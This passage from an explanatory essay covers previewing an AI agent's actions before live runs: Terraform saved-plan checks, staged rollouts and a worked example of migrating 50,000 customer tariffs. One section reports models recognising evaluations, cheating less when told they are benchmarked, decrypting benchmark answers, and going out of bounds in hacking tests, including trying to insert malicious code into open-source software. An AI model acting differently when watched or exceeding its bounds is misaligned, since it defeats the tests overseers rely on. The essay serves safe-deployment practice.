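4. The engineer runs `terraform apply tfplan`, and Terraform locks the state record so that nobody else can write to it.
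5. Terraform compares the lineage and serial in the file with the latest ones, and stops if either differs.
6. If both match, Terraform carries out the saved actions.

If a colleague adds a firewall rule after the engineer makes the plan, the serial rises, say from 41 to 42. Terraform then rejects the plan with the message "Saved plan is stale", as apparentlymart explains in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The check covers the whole state record, so even an unrelated change makes the plan stale. Terraform holds the lock only while a command runs, not during the hours of review between planning and applying, so the lock can't replace this check.

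After a refusal, the engineer has to make a new plan. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, but *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests saving both as text files and comparing those. The reviewer can then focus on the lines that differ.

A plan that fails partway also needs replacing. Its first few changes may already be in place, so running it again would start from a state the reviewer never saw. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user describes a live run that stopped with an error, after which Terraform still treated the plan as stale.

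The check has a serious weakness because the serial rises only when Terraform writes a new state record. If someone changes the system by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial stays at 41 and Terraform still accepts the saved plan. Making a fresh plan immediately before the live run and comparing its text with the approved one catches many of these changes, but it misses settings that Terraform doesn't track. For example, if an administrator has attached a backup schedule to a storage volume by hand, updating another setting on that volume may remove the schedule without this appearing in the plan.

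The live run also has to use the same files as the preview. For a live run on another machine, HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends archiving the whole working folder after planning and unpacking it at the same path. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the software components it depends on have changed, as happened to a user in Satish B's *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply with Github actions pipeline* (2026).

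These protections work only if the engineer includes the saved plan file. Without one, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. With the option `-auto-approve`, it doesn't ask, so it may carry out a plan that nobody has read. Atlantis, which makes a tool for running Terraform in teams, described in 2018 how two engineers' changes can conflict. A saved plan would have stopped the second engineer, but Atlantis noted that few people made one because running `terraform apply` directly was easier.

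A company can remove that temptation by having a separate program make all live changes and accept only saved plans. The program also has to check that the plan was approved, because Terraform doesn't. HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that Terraform treats handing over the plan file as approval and runs it without prompting for confirmation. An agent that could replace the file after the review could therefore run anything its permissions allow. To prevent this, the program can store a digital fingerprint of the file when the reviewer approves it and check that the file still matches before the live run.

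### Agents that can tell they are in a test

When the agent chooses its actions anew on the live system, a preview is also weaker evidence of what it will do if the agent recognises the preview as a test. A sandbox often contains clues, such as fake card numbers or a mail server that never gets a reply. The agent may be more careful than usual because it expects to be graded, which leads to missed hazards, or less careful because it assumes nothing is real, which leads to false alarms.

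Some models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a later model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

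OpenAI's evidence, from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is closer to an agent's preview. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra continue each one, and used another model to simulate the tools. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models.

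The simulation was still fairly convincing. Another model, shown a real session and a simulated one, picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than its predecessor, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested. Awareness that appears in the written reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model may also recognise a test without writing it down.

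Signs of evaluation awareness were far more common in scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because the model showed so much awareness and testing lasted only a few days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

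There is less evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes what an agent does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if an agent recognized a preview as a test, an effect that large would make the preview look much safer than the live run.

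Anthropic also found a link between test awareness and behaviour in its own tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, signals inside the model connected test awareness to a concrete choice. Writing on LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

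An agent can also mistake the live system for a test. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access, Astra went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. But in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds. An engineer therefore can't dismiss harmful behaviour in a preview just because the agent recognised that it was a preview.

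None of this affects a replay of fixed commands, because the agent makes no new decisions. The reviewer saw the commands and their effects, whatever the agent suspected when it wrote them. The exceptions are scripts that behave differently depending on where they run, for instance by checking the server's name, and scripts that use a language model to choose the next step. The reviewer should look for both before approving a script.

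If the agent has to perform the task again on the live system, the engineer can make the sandbox more realistic and compare how the agent behaves there and in monitored live runs. Limits on the live account matter more, because they apply whether or not the agent can distinguish the sandbox from the live system. For example, an agent without permission to delete invoices can't delete them in either setting.

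### Starting with a small part

A staged live run starts with a small part of the task and continues only if the results match the preview. Film crews similarly use postvis to check new footage while the set is still standing and they can reshoot. A crew can throw away a bad take, but even the first stage of an agent's run affects real people, so that stage should be as small as possible.

Before the live run begins, the engineer uses the preview to set the stop conditions, because a surprise is easy to explain away afterwards. After each stage, a program outside the agent's control lists the actual changes and compares them with the predicted ones.

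The most serious result is a change that the preview didn't show, which is usually a reason to stop. A predicted change that didn't happen may be harmless. In one HashiCorp example, Terraform's plan listed two changes but the live run made only one. Terraform would have to reread some data during the run, so the plan marked a resource that depended on the data as likely to change. The data hadn't changed, so Terraform didn't change the resource. An engineer who knows about such cases can exempt them in advance.

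Some effects appear only later, such as a wrong amount on a bill the company produces overnight. The engineer then has to wait before starting the next stage, and the longer the wait, the more likely the preview of the remaining work is to be out of date. Running a new preview before each stage solves this.

Carrying out the plan in stages doesn't help with an action that can't be split into smaller ones, such as deleting a database or sending a single large payment. It also can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, though it can limit how many are sent or leaked.

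### A change to 50,000 customer records

Updating customer records is one of the jobs that OpenAI suggests for its agents in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Imagine an energy supplier that is closing its "Basic" tariff and moving 50,000 customers to "Standard", which has the same list price. An agent writes the updates and runs them overnight in a full copy of the database. The preview shows a new tariff in 50,000 records, with no changes to prices and no emails. In the morning, a reviewer approves the stored updates, which look like this:

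`UPDATE customers SET tariff = 'Standard', version = 8 WHERE id = 1041 AND version = 7`

The version number rises by one whenever any program edits the record. If customer 1041 has changed her address since the preview, her record is no longer at version 7, so the command does nothing and the program counts the record as skipped. The database checks the version and makes the change in a single step, so no other edit can happen in between. On a normal day about 100 of these customers edit their records, so the engineer expects to skip about 0.2%.

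The program picks the records for each batch at random and follows this stop rule:

- Stop at once if any record shows a change that the preview didn't, or if the system sends an email or charges a customer.
- Stop if the number of skipped records in a batch reaches the limit in the table.

| Batch | Records | Expected skips | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 8 |
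| 3 to 6 | 10,000 each | 20 each | 35 |
| 7 | 8,900 | 18 | 32 |

If customers edit their records independently and at the usual rate, fewer than one batch in 500 would stop by chance. The batches grow because each clean result justifies a larger risk. After 100 records without a surprise, the earlier estimate (3 divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% have a problem, which could still mean 1,500 customers. After 1,100 clean records the limit falls to about 130 of the remaining customers, and after 11,100 it falls to about 11.

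In the first batch, all 100 tariffs change as planned, but two customers' monthly prices rise from £36 to £40, so the program stops. The live database has a trigger, missing from the sandbox copy, that recalculates the price whenever the tariff changes. The recalculation removed an old 10% loyalty discount.

The program saved the old values, so it can undo the batch. It first checks that each record is still at version 8, to avoid overwriting anything a customer has since edited. Restoring the tariff sets off the same trigger, so the program has to restore the two prices afterwards and then check them. The bills go out at night, so neither customer has paid too much.

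The engineer adds the trigger to the sandbox and repeats the preview, which now shows that 1,100 customers would lose their discount. The first batch of 100 random customers had an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 customers had the discount, that batch would have had a 90% chance of including none of them. The third batch would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but by then about 11 customers would have had the wrong price.

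The agent rewrites the updates to preserve the discount, the reviewer approves the new preview, and the run starts again with 100 records. This time all the results match the preview, including the bills the next morning. The engineer makes a new preview of the remaining records and continues with the second and third batches, which also match.

The fourth batch stops after 1,700 records, when the program skips its 35th record. Another team has started a job that updates customers' marketing preferences, which raises the version numbers of their records. The skipped customers are still on their old tariff and nobody has lost anything, so the engineer waits for the other job to finish, makes a new preview of the remaining records, and asks the reviewer to approve it.
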